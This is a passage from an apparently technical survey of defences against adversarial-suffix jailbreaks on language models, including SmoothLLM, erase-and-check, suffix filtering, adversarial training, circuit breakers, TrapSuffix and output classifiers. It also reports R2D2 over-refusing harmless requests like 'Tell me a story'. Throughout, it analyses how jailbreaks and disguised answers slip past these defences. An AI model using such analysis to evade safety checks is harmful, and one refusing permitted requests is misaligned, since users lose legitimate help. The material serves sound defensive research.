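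$$\text{DSP}=\sum_{N/2\,\le\, j\,\le\, N}\frac{N!}{j!\,(N-j)!}\;\alpha^{j}(1-\alpha)^{N-j}$$

DSP stands for defence success probability. The sum starts at half the copies, rounded up, because a tie counts as a refusal. For ten copies it gives:

| Attack fails on one copy with probability | At least half of ten copies are safe with probability |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.994 |
| 0.5 | 0.623 |
| 0.3 | 0.150 |

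Voting helps only when suffixes are brittle enough that the attack usually fails on a single copy, in which case the defence is nearly certain to succeed. If the attack usually works on a single copy, ten copies protect the user less well than one would, because the vote makes the more common result more likely.

An average over many suffixes can hide the ones that resist alteration. Suppose half the suffixes always fail on an altered copy of the prompt and the other half fail with probability 0.3. The average failure probability is 0.65, for which the formula would give the defence a success probability of 0.905. The correct figure is 0.575, the average of 1 for the first half and 0.150 for the second. An attacker who can test suffixes in advance would keep only the resistant half, and the defence would then succeed with probability 0.150.

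### What SmoothLLM costs

A service has to run the model $N$ times for every prompt, harmless or not. The copies can run in parallel, so the delay grows slowly. In the tests on Vicuna, two copies took 3.7 seconds and ten took 4.2. The total computation still rises with every copy. Robey and colleagues compare this with the attack, which needs about 256,000 queries and 90 minutes on a similar machine to produce one suffix. The comparison favours the defence less for a universal suffix, because the attacker makes it once and uses it many times, while the service runs the extra copies on every request.

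The larger cost is in quality, because the user receives an answer to a damaged prompt. Robey and colleagues measured it with PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physical tasks on which guessing gives 50%. With 5% of the characters changed and ten copies, the results were:

| Model | No defence | Overwritten block | Scattered replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 76.7% | 67.0% | 62.1% |
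| Vicuna-13B | 77.4% | 68.7% | 66.1% |

Using twenty copies reduced the loss, with scores of 70.3% and 71.9% for the overwritten block. The alteration that broke the suffixes most reliably therefore also did more harm on ordinary questions. On a test of whether models follow detailed instructions, performance fell steadily as $q$ rose, and Robey and colleagues considered the loss manageable only for $q$ up to about 5%. That value was enough to halve the ASR, and larger values generally lowered it further.

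They also described a variant to avoid the loss. It treats the prompt as an attack only if every copy obtains a harmful answer, and otherwise returns the model's answer to the original prompt. They reported GCG success rates of at most 2% and no loss on the instruction test. But the rule as printed cannot explain those rates, because when the altered copies of an attack fail, it would return the answer to the intact attack. The description probably contains an error, which makes the reported improvement hard to assess.

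### The certificate and its assumption

Experiments can show only how a defence fares against the attacks that someone has tried. Robey and colleagues wanted a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that covers every attack of a stated kind. They assumed that a suffix is *k-unstable*: the attack fails whenever at least $k$ characters of the suffix differ from the original, and works whenever fewer do. The probability $\alpha$ then becomes a matter of counting. Suppose a prompt has $L$ characters, $L_S$ of them in the suffix, and the defence replaces $r$ characters at random positions. If $X$ is the number of these that fall in the suffix, then

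$$\Pr[X=i]=\binom{L_S}{i}\binom{L-L_S}{r-i}\Big/\binom{L}{r}$$

$\alpha$ is the sum of these probabilities from $i=k$ upwards, with a small correction for replacements that happen to match the original character. Substituting $\alpha$ into the formula for the vote gives the guaranteed DSP.

The DSP depends heavily on $k$. An average attack prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix. If SmoothLLM replaces 5% of the prompt's characters, it changes eight, and four or five of these typically fall in the suffix. With ten copies and an alphabet of 100 characters, the formulas give a DSP of almost exactly 1 for $k=2$, about 0.66 for $k=5$, and practically zero for $k=8$. A service can compensate for a larger $k$ by changing more characters, but this reduces quality further.

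The certificate covers every suffix that satisfies the assumption for a given $k$, whatever method produced it, but it sets no upper limit on the $k$ that an attacker might achieve. Robey and colleagues justified the assumption with GCG suffixes, and GCG's search does not select for suffixes that survive character changes. They also tried an attack adapted to SmoothLLM, whose random character changes block the gradients that GCG needs. They optimised suffixes against a similar defence that lets gradients through, then used them on SmoothLLM. The adapted suffixes were no stronger than ordinary ones, but this is evidence only about that method.

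Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption itself. They changed increasing numbers of characters in GCG and PAIR attacks on 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. The ASR did not drop to zero at any particular $k$. It fell quickly at first and then levelled off above zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with scattered replacements, they fitted the curve

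$$\text{ASR}(k)\approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013$$

where $k$ is the number of changed characters. PAIR's success rate fell more slowly and generally levelled off higher. Kumarappan and Mehrotra called the old assumption "overly conservative". For attacks that survive $k$ or more changes the opposite is true, because the old certificate treats their success as impossible and so promises too much.

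Their replacement allows for such survivors. A suffix is $(k,\varepsilon)$-unstable if the attack succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$ on copies in which at least $k$ of its characters have changed. This gives the lower bound

$$\alpha\ge(1-\varepsilon)\Pr[X\ge k]$$

and setting $\varepsilon=0$ returns essentially the original condition. The bound assumes the worst about copies with fewer than $k$ changes, namely that the attack always works on them. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also derived a tighter bound that uses the fitted curve for these copies.

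In their worked example, an organisation wants to stop GCG attacks on Llama 2 with a probability of at least 95% and accepts $\varepsilon=0.05$. On the fitted curve, the ASR falls below 5% at six changed characters, so $k=6$. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and 10% of the characters replaced, they concluded that ten copies would typically suffice. Under their simpler bound, $\alpha$ is at least about 0.93, so even two copies would meet the target.

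Those numbers depend almost entirely on $\varepsilon$, which comes from measurements of existing attacks. The fitted curve also averages over suffixes, but the vote requires a value for the particular suffix an attacker sends. As in the example with resistant and fragile halves, the average can overstate the protection against the strongest suffixes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assumed an attacker who does not adapt to the random copies, and they noted that the curve needs refitting for each model, attack and type of alteration. Their guarantee therefore applies to attacks like those already measured. A more robust kind of suffix would need new measurements and could have a much larger $\varepsilon$.

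### Alterations that keep the meaning

Random character changes damage the request along with the suffix. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) keeps SmoothLLM's copies and majority vote but makes each copy by rewriting the prompt in a way meant to preserve its meaning. The seven kinds of rewriting are correcting spelling, putting verbs in the past tense, replacing words with synonyms, translating into French, summarising, paraphrasing, and reformatting the text with headings and lists. The model can do all of these itself when prompted.

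The best way to rewrite a prompt depends on the prompt. Spelling correction can change most of a GCG suffix but hardly affects a fluent PAIR prompt. A summary can remove the invented story around a harmful request, but it may drop details that an honest user needs. Ji and colleagues therefore trained a small additional network to choose rewritings for each prompt. They rewarded the network when the model refused an attack or correctly answered a harmless question.

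They reported better robustness than earlier defences against GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, and good results on harmless instructions. The method needs more computation than SmoothLLM because the model has to write each altered copy before answering it. It also shares paraphrasing's weakness, because the rewriting model reads the attack. In one of their examples, the spelling corrector turned the fragments of a GCG suffix into readable sentences about scenarios and formats instead of deleting them. In another, a summary of a PAIR prompt still told the model to begin with an agreeable phrase. In both cases, the model still had to recognise and refuse the harmful request.

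### Erase-and-check

A suffix attack adds text to a harmful request that a filter might have flagged without the suffix. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) uses this to build a guarantee that does not depend on small changes to the prompt disabling the suffix. Its procedure, erase-and-check, runs a safety filter on the complete prompt, then removes tokens one at a time from the end, running the filter after each removal, until it has removed $d$ tokens. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version.

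Suppose an attacker adds a suffix of 12 tokens and $d$ is 20. After 12 removals, the remaining text is exactly the original request. If the filter flags that request, the procedure blocks the attack, whatever the 12 tokens were and however the attacker found them. For a harmful request $P$ and any suffix $s$ of at most $d$ tokens, this means

$$\Pr[\text{erase-and-check blocks }P+s]\ge\Pr[\text{filter flags }P]$$

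The probabilities account for a filter that sometimes gives different answers to the same text. Calculating the guarantee for a set of requests requires only the filter's detection rate on the plain requests, without running any attacks.

Kumar and colleagues tried two filters. Llama 2, instructed to classify prompts, recognised 92% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task, recognised all 120 held out for testing. The Llama 2 filter is therefore guaranteed to block at least 92% of AdvBench requests on average, even with a suffix of up to $d$ tokens designed against this procedure. The system ASR on that set can be at most 8%, and lower if the protected model refuses some of the prompts that get through.

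The guarantee does not cover longer suffixes or requests that the filter misses in their plain form. An attacker who rewords the request creates a new $P$, which the filter may not recognise. AdvBench requests are short and openly harmful, so detecting 92% or 100% of them is weak evidence that a filter would catch subtler ones. The DistilBERT filter was also trained on other AdvBench requests, which makes its perfect score even less informative.

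More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm. With $d=20$, the filter examines 21 versions of each prompt. If each check of a harmless prompt had an independent false positive rate of 0.1%, the rate for the whole procedure would be

$$1-(1-0.001)^{21}\approx 2.1\%$$

Real checks are not independent because the versions share most of their text. Shortening can also make a harmless prompt look harmful. "How do I kill a frozen process?" is a normal computing question, but without its last two words it becomes "How do I kill a". For this reason, Kumar and colleagues included shortened harmless prompts in DistilBERT's training. They also tested the procedure on harmless prompts generated with ChatGPT. It correctly classified about 97% of them with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT, though real users' prompts may be more varied.

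The method needs much more computation if the attacker can scatter tokens through the prompt instead of inserting them in one block. For one block of up to 20 tokens in a 50-token prompt, the filter has to check 811 versions. If the 20 tokens can be scattered, there are more than 47 trillion ways to remove exactly 20 of the 50. In tests with DistilBERT, the filter took 28 seconds per prompt to check for up to six scattered tokens, and 0.3 seconds to check for one block of up to 30.

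Kumar and colleagues also tried shortcuts that give up the guarantee. They adapted GCG to attack the DistilBERT filter, and 12 added tokens reduced its detection rate to zero when it checked only the complete prompt. Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions raised detection to over 90%. Another shortcut removed one token at a time, choosing the token whose removal made the filter rate the rest as most harmful. After nine rounds it caught more than 94% of the attacked prompts, with false alarms on fewer than 4% of harmless prompts. The attacks targeted the filter on the complete prompt, so these results do not show how well the shortcuts would withstand an attack designed against them.

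### Finding and removing the suffix

Erase-and-check tries many possible cuts because the suffix's starting point is unknown. In *Adversarial Suffix Filtering*, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) trained a system to find that point and make one cut. A segmentation model first divides the prompt into roughly sentence-length pieces. A version of BERT, a small language model from 2018, then classifies each piece as normal or as part of a suffix. The system deletes the pieces classified as suffix and sends the rest to the protected model, or it can raise an alarm instead.

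To reduce mistakes, the system keeps a suspicious piece if it has normal pieces on both sides, since a real suffix comes at the end, or if it contains only the word "question" or "answer". The two models together have 387 million parameters and need 1.7 gigabytes of graphics memory. The defence runs the protected model only once and needs no access to its internals.

Khachaturov and Mullins trained the classifier on 52,000 harmless instructions and 419,429 suffixes. The suffixes came from GCG and from AmpleGCG and AmpleGCG-Plus, which are language models trained to write them. In the main test, the attacker had 20 suffixes for each harmful request, and the attack counted as a success if any of them worked:

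| Protected model | Source of suffixes | ASR without filtering | ASR with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AmpleGCG | 81.1% | 1.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AmpleGCG-Plus | 93.1% | 4.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | AmpleGCG | 92.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4 | AmpleGCG-Plus | 18.4% | 3.9% |

The paper's abstract gives the remaining success rate as below 4%, but the GPT-3.5 result is more than four times as high. In one of the failures, the system deleted most of a suffix but left two ordinary words, which were enough to make GPT-3.5 comply. Khachaturov and Mullins blamed the model's weak safety training. The system depends on that training because it removes only the suffix and relies on the model to refuse the harmful request. The researchers excluded Vicuna from the test because it answered 53.5% of the harmful requests without any suffix.

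The system removed 76.4% of the suffixes completely. Success rates fell by much more than the removal rate alone would suggest, which fits SmoothLLM's evidence that even partial damage stops many suffixes. The system deleted the whole prompt in 2.9% of cases. It also worked on attacks that other researchers had designed to get past perplexity filters. On a sample of 50 requests to GPT-3.5, it reduced the success rates of two such attacks from 80% to 18% and from 78% to 16%.

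On ordinary tasks, scores for arithmetic problems and factual questions changed by at most 1.5% in either direction. Scores fell more on two multiple-choice tests of common sense. On HellaSwag they fell by 3.0% for Mistral-7B and 3.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, and on WinoGrande by 3.9% and 5.1% respectively. In deletion mode, the system can wrongly delete part of a harmless prompt without warning the user, and the model then answers a different question from the one the user asked.

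The test suffixes came from the same family of generators as the training data, which favours the classifier. Khachaturov and Mullins reported no attack optimised against their own system. The low success rates against this defence therefore apply to known kinds of suffix, and unlike erase-and-check, it has no guarantee for unfamiliar ones.

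## Can a model be trained to resist suffixes?

Paraphrasing, SmoothLLM and suffix removal damage or delete the suffix, then rely on the model to refuse the harmful request. A developer can also train the model to refuse while the suffix is still in place. This defence is part of the model, so it lowers the undefended ASR and remains in downloaded copies. But anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away, and Jain and colleagues pointed out that such an attacker doesn't need a suffix.

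### Training against the worst attack

Adversarial training means attacking a model during its training and teaching it to respond correctly to the attacks. Researchers first developed it for image classifiers. Its objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in T(x)}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights of the model $f_\theta$, $x$ is an input, $y$ is the correct output and $T(x)$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner maximum finds the change $\delta$ that does the most damage, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to reduce the average damage over the training data. For suffix attacks, $T(x)$ contains every token sequence of a given length that could follow the request.

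Language models need a slightly different version, because the attacker wants one particular kind of wrong output. The inner search looks for the suffix $\delta^\star$ that makes a harmful opening $\hat y$ most probable. The training then raises the probability of a refusal $y$ and lowers that of $\hat y$, with the suffix present:

$$\min_\theta\;-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x,\delta^\star)-\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x,\delta^\star)\big]$$

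The strongest suffix, $\delta^\star$, depends on the weights, so a suffix found before an update may no longer be the strongest after it, and the search has to continue throughout training. This is practical for images, where even thorough adversarial training uses fewer than ten gradient steps per update. GCG needs thousands of model evaluations to produce one suffix, which takes about 20 minutes for a model with seven billion parameters on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. In a short training run of 500 updates with eight new suffixes each, the search alone would take more than 1,300 processor hours.

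Jain and colleagues avoided this cost by leaving out the search. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model without safety training, on ordinary instructions mixed with harmful prompts that people had written to test a chatbot. The correct answer to each harmful prompt was a refusal. These were the results:

| Training | ASR, plain request | ASR, with GCG suffix | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
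| Ordinary instructions only | 95% | 96% | 48.5% |
| 20% harmful prompts from the start | 94% | 96% | 45.0% |
| 20% harmful prompts added afterwards | 89% | 95% | 47.4% |

The model hardly learned to refuse even harmful requests without a suffix, so the experiment is weak evidence about suffixes in particular. A stronger version of the training, which also lowered the probability of the harmful answers, made the model repeat "cannot" or "harm" in reply to most instructions. When the training used a smaller share of harmful prompts, the model repeated a single token endlessly.

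### R2D2

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues were the first to make training against GCG work, in *HarmBench* (2024). They evaluated their training method, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), on the HarmBench test set, which has 510 harmful requests and a standard procedure for comparing attacks.

R2D2 saves time by keeping a pool of 180 attack prompts throughout training instead of starting each search afresh. Before each update, it draws eight prompts from the pool, improves each with five steps of GCG against the current model, and then trains the model to refuse them. Every 50 updates, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. A third term in the loss rewards good answers to ordinary instructions, which prevents the kind of collapse Jain and colleagues saw. The run took 16 hours on eight A100s.

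They started from the base version of Mistral 7B and compared the result with Zephyr 7B, which other developers had built from the same base without safety training. The table also includes Llama 2 7B Chat, which had ordinary safety training. TAP is similar to PAIR but explores several lines of rewriting at once. AutoDAN here means the method that mutates hand-written jailbreaks, not the word-by-word method of the same name.

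| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |
| None (plain request) | about 65% | 14.2% | 0.8% |

R2D2 protected against GCG much better than Llama 2's safety training did, but it protected much worse against readable attacks. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that developers may need to train against several kinds of attack. The R2D2 model complied with plain requests more often than with requests that carried a GCG suffix, perhaps partly because it had learned to refuse requests containing strings like those used in its training. An attacker could therefore do better by leaving out the suffix, so 5.5% understates what an attacker could achieve.

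R2D2 scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, which rates a model's conversation on a scale up to 10, while Mistral's own instruction-tuned model scored 6.5. Mazeika and colleagues took this as a sign that R2D2 had kept its general performance, but later tests found a serious problem with how it handled ordinary requests.

Tan and colleagues attributed GCG's low success rate on GPT-OSS-20B to the model's size. In the wider HarmBench comparison, however, Mazeika and colleagues tested models from 7 to 70 billion parameters in six families and found no link between size and robustness within a family. Robustness differed greatly between families, which suggests that training data and methods help explain why some models resist GCG better than others.

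### Attacks on embeddings

The first layer of a language model turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. An attack that changes those numbers directly does not have to pick from a fixed vocabulary. It can follow the gradient in small steps, as an attack on an image does. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, used this to make the inner search cheap. Their attack adds a small vector $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each token in the harmful request and updates all of them together:

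$$\delta^{t+1}=\delta^{t}+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^{t})\big),\qquad \lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\varepsilon$ limits how far each embedding may move. Ten steps are enough.

Of the two training methods, CAT keeps R2D2's three-part loss. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) explains that the adversarial part teaches the model to respond harmlessly under attack, while the part trained on ordinary data preserves its usefulness. The other method, CAPO, needs no ordinary data because it penalises departures from the original model's behaviour.

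Xhonneux and colleagues measured 3.2 seconds for one weight update, compared with 26 minutes for R2D2. They estimated a reduction in total computation by a factor of at least 299, assuming that R2D2 makes 2,000 updates with 32 attacked prompts each, as in its public code. The HarmBench paper describes 500 updates with eight prompts each, and with those numbers CAPO would reduce computation by a factor of only about 20.

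They tested each model on 40 HarmBench requests before and after training. They also wrote 40 harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story", phrased as commands like HarmBench's harmful ones.

| Model and method | ASR, GCG | ASR, PAIR | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 70% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 100% → 100% | 5.8 → 4.6 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 25% → 5% | 40% → 40% | 97.5% → 65% | 8.1 → 7.4 |
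| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 25% → 0% | 40% → 0% | 97.5% → 90% | 8.1 → 7.5 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 87.5% → 17.5% | 90% → 77.5% | 100% → 100% | 6.7 → 5.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, CAT | 42.5% → 5% | 0% → 0% | 97.5% → 95% | 6.3 → 6.0 |

With 40 requests, 5% means two successes, and a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. Still, the fall in GCG's success is large and consistent, and it came from the attacks used in training. When the researchers trained Gemma and Phi-3 in the same way but without attacks, GCG's success rate changed by only 2.5 percentage points.

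In experiments, this training protected models against suffixes, but there is no guarantee that it will. The perturbations used in training stay close to the request's embeddings, whereas a suffix adds new tokens and leaves the request unchanged, so it isn't obvious that the training should help. An attack on the embeddings with no limit on $\varepsilon$ still broke every trained model, though such an attack needs white-box access.

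R2D2 answered only 42.5% of the harmless requests. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it began with "Could you please". Harmful prompts in the training data are mostly commands, so the model had apparently learned to treat the imperative form as a sign of harm. Common knowledge tests miss this error because they don't use the chat format in which the model learned to refuse. When Xhonneux and colleagues put 5,700 exam questions into that format, R2D2 refused 308 of them. Their own version of Zephyr, trained with less compute, still refused 217.

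### Short suffixes in training, long ones in attacks

Another difficulty with training directly on suffixes is that an attacker can choose one longer than any used in training. The search for training suffixes already takes a lot of computation, and very long suffixes would require even more. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), Fu and colleagues (2025) found theoretical and practical evidence that training on suffixes of a given length protects against quadratically longer ones.

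In their analysis, the risk that remains depends on the ratio

$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{attack}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}$$

where $M_{\text{attack}}$ and $M_{\text{train}}$ are the lengths of the suffixes in the attack and in training. Doubling the training length keeps the ratio the same against attacks four times as long. The proof concerns a much simplified transformer that solves regression problems from examples in its prompt. For real language models, the support comes from experiments in which the ASR rose and fell with this ratio. The result applies to length only, and does not promise protection against a different search method or a readable prompt.

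MixAT, a method from 2025, combines the two kinds of training by adding some attacks made of real tokens to the attacks on embeddings. Training with it takes about as long as with CAT or CAPO.

### Refusals deeper in the answer

All these methods train the model to begin its answer with a refusal. Qi and colleagues called ordinary safety training shallow because it, too, acts mostly on the first few tokens. Once a suffix has produced a compliant opening, a shallowly trained model often continues to comply, because its training contained few answers that begin by complying and then refuse.

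Qi and colleagues built each training example from a harmful request, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. In half of the examples $k$ was zero, which gave an ordinary refusal, and in the rest it was a random number up to 100. The model learned to produce the refusal whatever came before it. They also trained the model on ordinary instructions paired with its own earlier answers, to keep its other behaviour stable.

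In Llama-2-7B-Chat, this training lowered the attack success rate from 51.5% to 2.9% when the model was forced to start its response with ten tokens of a harmful answer. Under the GCG attack, the rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench requests, and from 36.5% to 18.4% on the paper's own set of harmful instructions. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval dropped slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The training contained no adversarial suffixes, so the fall in GCG's success supports the view that shallow refusals are part of the weakness. They cannot be the whole weakness, because GCG still succeeded on nearly one request in five. A suffix stays in the prompt for the whole answer and can keep weakening the refusal signal after the opening, whereas a forced opening leaves the prompt unchanged, so the model can still read a plainly harmful request.

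### Circuit breakers

Andy Zou, first author of the GCG paper, worked with another group of colleagues on a defence that targets a model's internal representations instead of training it to refuse. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) builds on the observation that a model must represent harmful content internally in order to write it. Attack prompts can vary endlessly, but each must produce such a representation to succeed. If training makes that representation unusable, the wording of the attack should matter much less.

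The method uses two sets of text, one with harmful requests and answers and one with ordinary conversations. Let $h_0$ be the activations of the original model on a text and $h_\theta$ those of the model in training. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=c_s\max\big(0,\cos(h_\theta(x_{\text{harm}}),h_0(x_{\text{harm}}))\big)+c_r\big\lVert h_\theta(x_{\text{ord}})-h_0(x_{\text{ord}})\big\rVert_2$$

The cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The first term is zero once the activations on harmful text are at right angles to the original ones, and the second keeps the activations on ordinary text as they were. The weight $c_s$ falls during training while $c_r$ rises. When the trained model starts to write a harmful answer, its activations move to a state that no longer supports the harmful content, and the text usually becomes nonsense.

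Zou and his colleagues tested the method with HarmBench requests. GCG's success rate fell from 88.7% to 11.2% on Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 44.5% to 2.5% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. MT-Bench scores hardly changed, falling from 7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama. The method also protected against readable attacks such as PAIR, which R2D2 had done little to stop. The training included no attack prompts, so the defence could not have learned to recognise GCG's strings. Researchers who later designed attacks against circuit breakers succeeded far more often than GCG had in these tests.

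### TrapSuffix

A defence can also aim at the attacker's search. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, fine-tune a model so that a search either gets stuck or ends in a suffix that the defender can recognise. They choose 100 trap tokens that are rare in ordinary text, and keep the choice secret. For each harmful request they make a random suffix $S$ and a copy $S'$ in which trap tokens replace some of the others. If $L$ is the loss that GCG tries to minimise, the first part of the training loss is

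$$\max\big(0,\;L(S')-L(S)+\gamma\big)$$

The first part becomes zero when the trap suffix scores better for the attacker than the random one by at least the margin $\gamma$. The second raises $L(S')$ so that a trap suffix still doesn't produce a harmful answer. The third shapes the gradients to direct the search towards trap tokens. The fourth trains the model to respond to trap suffixes with text that is neither harmful nor a refusal. Many attack programs stop as soon as a response contains no refusal phrase, so this text makes them stop too early. On two of the three models tested, every success that AutoDAN recorded was false.

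Du and colleagues ran five suffix attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B with 100 harmful requests, and compared the result with other defences on the same attacks. This is a selection:

| Defence | Average ASR | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | none |
| Perplexity filter | 36% | 13,120 MB |
| SmoothLLM | 23% | 2,185 MB |
| WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, on the prompt | below 1% | 28,924 MB |
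| TrapSuffix | 1% | 16 MB |

The paper's abstract gives the average as below 0.01%, but the results table shows 0.01 as a fraction, which is 1%. That figure also leaves out every successful attack whose suffix contained a trap token. Du and colleagues recorded 124 harmful answers and traced the suffixes behind 109 of them. If these counts cover all 1,500 attempts in the main test, as they appear to, the model gave a harmful answer in about 8% of cases. The other rows count every harmful answer. When TrapSuffix is counted the same way, it is still far better than the perplexity filter and SmoothLLM, but clearly worse than WildGuard.

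A service could get closer to the 1% by blocking any prompt that contains a trap token, but this would be an input filter and could block harmless prompts too. Du and colleagues set the tracing threshold at the 80th percentile of ordinary text, which by itself allows up to one in five harmless prompts to exceed it. The fine-tuning had mixed effects on other abilities. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Qwen lost 1.5 points, Llama 3 lost 0.7 and Vicuna lost 4.2.

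It is hard to tell from these experiments whether TrapSuffix removes the weakness or only misleads the search. Suffixes optimised on the original models all failed on the fine-tuned versions. Misdirection cannot explain that result, because it involved no search on the defended model. The loss may explain it. Its first part keeps random suffixes less effective than trap suffixes, and its second part makes trap suffixes less effective too, so together they should make harmful openings less likely after suffixes in general. But suffixes are brittle, and almost any change to the weights might have broken them. Testing the same suffixes on models fine-tuned only on ordinary data would help to separate these two explanations.

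The 124 harmful answers prove that working suffixes still exist. A GCG variant built to produce suffixes that transfer between models accounted for 91 of them, all with trap tokens. Du and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows some or all of the trap tokens and avoids them, but they used only ordinary GCG on Qwen with 25 requests. No attack succeeded, even when the search ran for up to 4,000 steps. This is weak evidence that the defence works against such an attacker, because GCG had succeeded on only four of 25 requests (16%) in a test without any defence. The researchers did not repeat the test with the variant that had produced most of the harmful answers, so nobody knows whether that variant needs the trap tokens or uses them only because the training made its search favour them.

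### Marking where text comes from

The last approach changes the architecture as well as the weights to address indirect prompt injection through retrieved documents. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) labels every token with its source: the system prompt, the model's own answer, the user, or untrusted outside material. The application assigns the labels, so no wording in a document can change them.

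A transformer decides how much one token draws on another by computing an attention score from a query vector $q_i$ and a key vector $k_j$. The new architecture adds a term that depends only on the two sources $r_i$ and $r_j$:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}+B_{r_i,r_j}$$

$B$ starts at a large negative value when the user's tokens or the model's own tokens attend to untrusted ones, and training then adjusts it. The model exponentiates the attention scores, so subtracting 10 from a token's score, for example, reduces its influence by a factor of about 22,000. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to use the labels and to ignore instructions from untrusted sources.

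Zhang and colleagues optimised GCG suffixes directly against Llama-3-8B to make it follow injected instructions. GCG succeeded in 50.71% of cases on the undefended model, 3.19% after ordinary fine-tuning on injection examples, and 1.44% with the new architecture. Most of the improvement against GCG therefore came from the fine-tuning. The architecture made more difference against NeuExe, another optimised attack, which succeeded in 48.4% of cases on the undefended model, 19.7% after fine-tuning, and 1.6% with the new architecture. On ordinary instructions, a judge preferred the new Llama model to the original about half the time, but the Mistral version won 42.7% of its comparisons.

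The low rates depend on correct labels. In the main training data, Zhang and colleagues inserted an attack into a trusted text and marked only the inserted words as untrusted. A real application usually can't identify which sentence of an email is the attack, so it would have to label the whole email as untrusted. They acknowledge that the model then ignores the legitimate content too.

They also report that the defence stopped every jailbreak in a test where jailbreaks had succeeded on 41% of requests to the original Mistral model. In that test they put the jailbreak prompts in the untrusted channel, next to a harmless task from elsewhere. But a person who attacks a chatbot types both the harmful request and the suffix into the user's channel. The architecture doesn't restrict attention to that channel, because the model must read the user's words to help them. Both parts carry the same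 label, and the application has no record of where the request ends and the suffix begins.

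## Can a separate check catch the attack or its answer?

An output filter can check the model's answer for harmful content without separating the user's request from the suffix. The suffix changes how the model responds, but the attacker still wants the same information. If someone asks how to make a poison, the attack succeeds only if the instructions appear in the answer, where the filter can look for them.

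An output filter also doesn't have to process the suffix, whereas an attacker can search for suffix tokens that mislead an input filter, as Kumar and colleagues did with their DistilBERT filter. To mislead an output filter, the attacker has to make the protected model write misleading text, so the search has to work through two models instead of one.

### Disguised answers

An output filter can catch only harmful content that it recognises. An attacker can tell the model to disguise its answer, for example with a cipher or by replacing the names of chemicals with harmless words. A filter can undo some disguises, such as a standard text encoding, from the answer alone. Others depend on a key that appears only in the prompt, and without the key the answer may look like ordinary text. A GCG suffix does not create a disguise by itself, because it is optimised to make the model begin its answer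 in plain, agreeable text. The attacker would have to add the instruction to disguise the answer separately and find a suffix that still works alongside it.

Disguises make the model's answers worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, measured this in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). They took GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and applied two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. The gap between the two worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

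### Classifiers and thresholds

Most filters of this kind are language models trained to classify text. Meta fine-tuned Llama Guard, an early example, to label a prompt or an answer according to a list of harm categories. A GCG prompt contains the harmful request in plain words alongside its meaningless suffix. In Du and colleagues' tests, WildGuard, a classifier of the same type, reduced the average ASR to below 1% by checking prompts alone. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) therefore seems to go too far when it argues that such filters cannot recognise meaningless suffixes because they classify only the surface of a text.

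A classifier gives each text a score, such as the probability that it is harmful, and the service blocks texts that score above a threshold chosen by the operator. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless prompts.

Suppose a service receives a million prompts and one in 10,000 is an attack. Its filter detects 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless prompts. (All these numbers are invented.) The filter catches 95 of the 100 attacks and blocks about 1,000 harmless prompts. If $\pi$ is the share of attacks in the traffic, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the probability that a blocked prompt is an attack is

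$$\Pr[\text{attack}\mid\text{blocked}]=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}\approx 0.087$$

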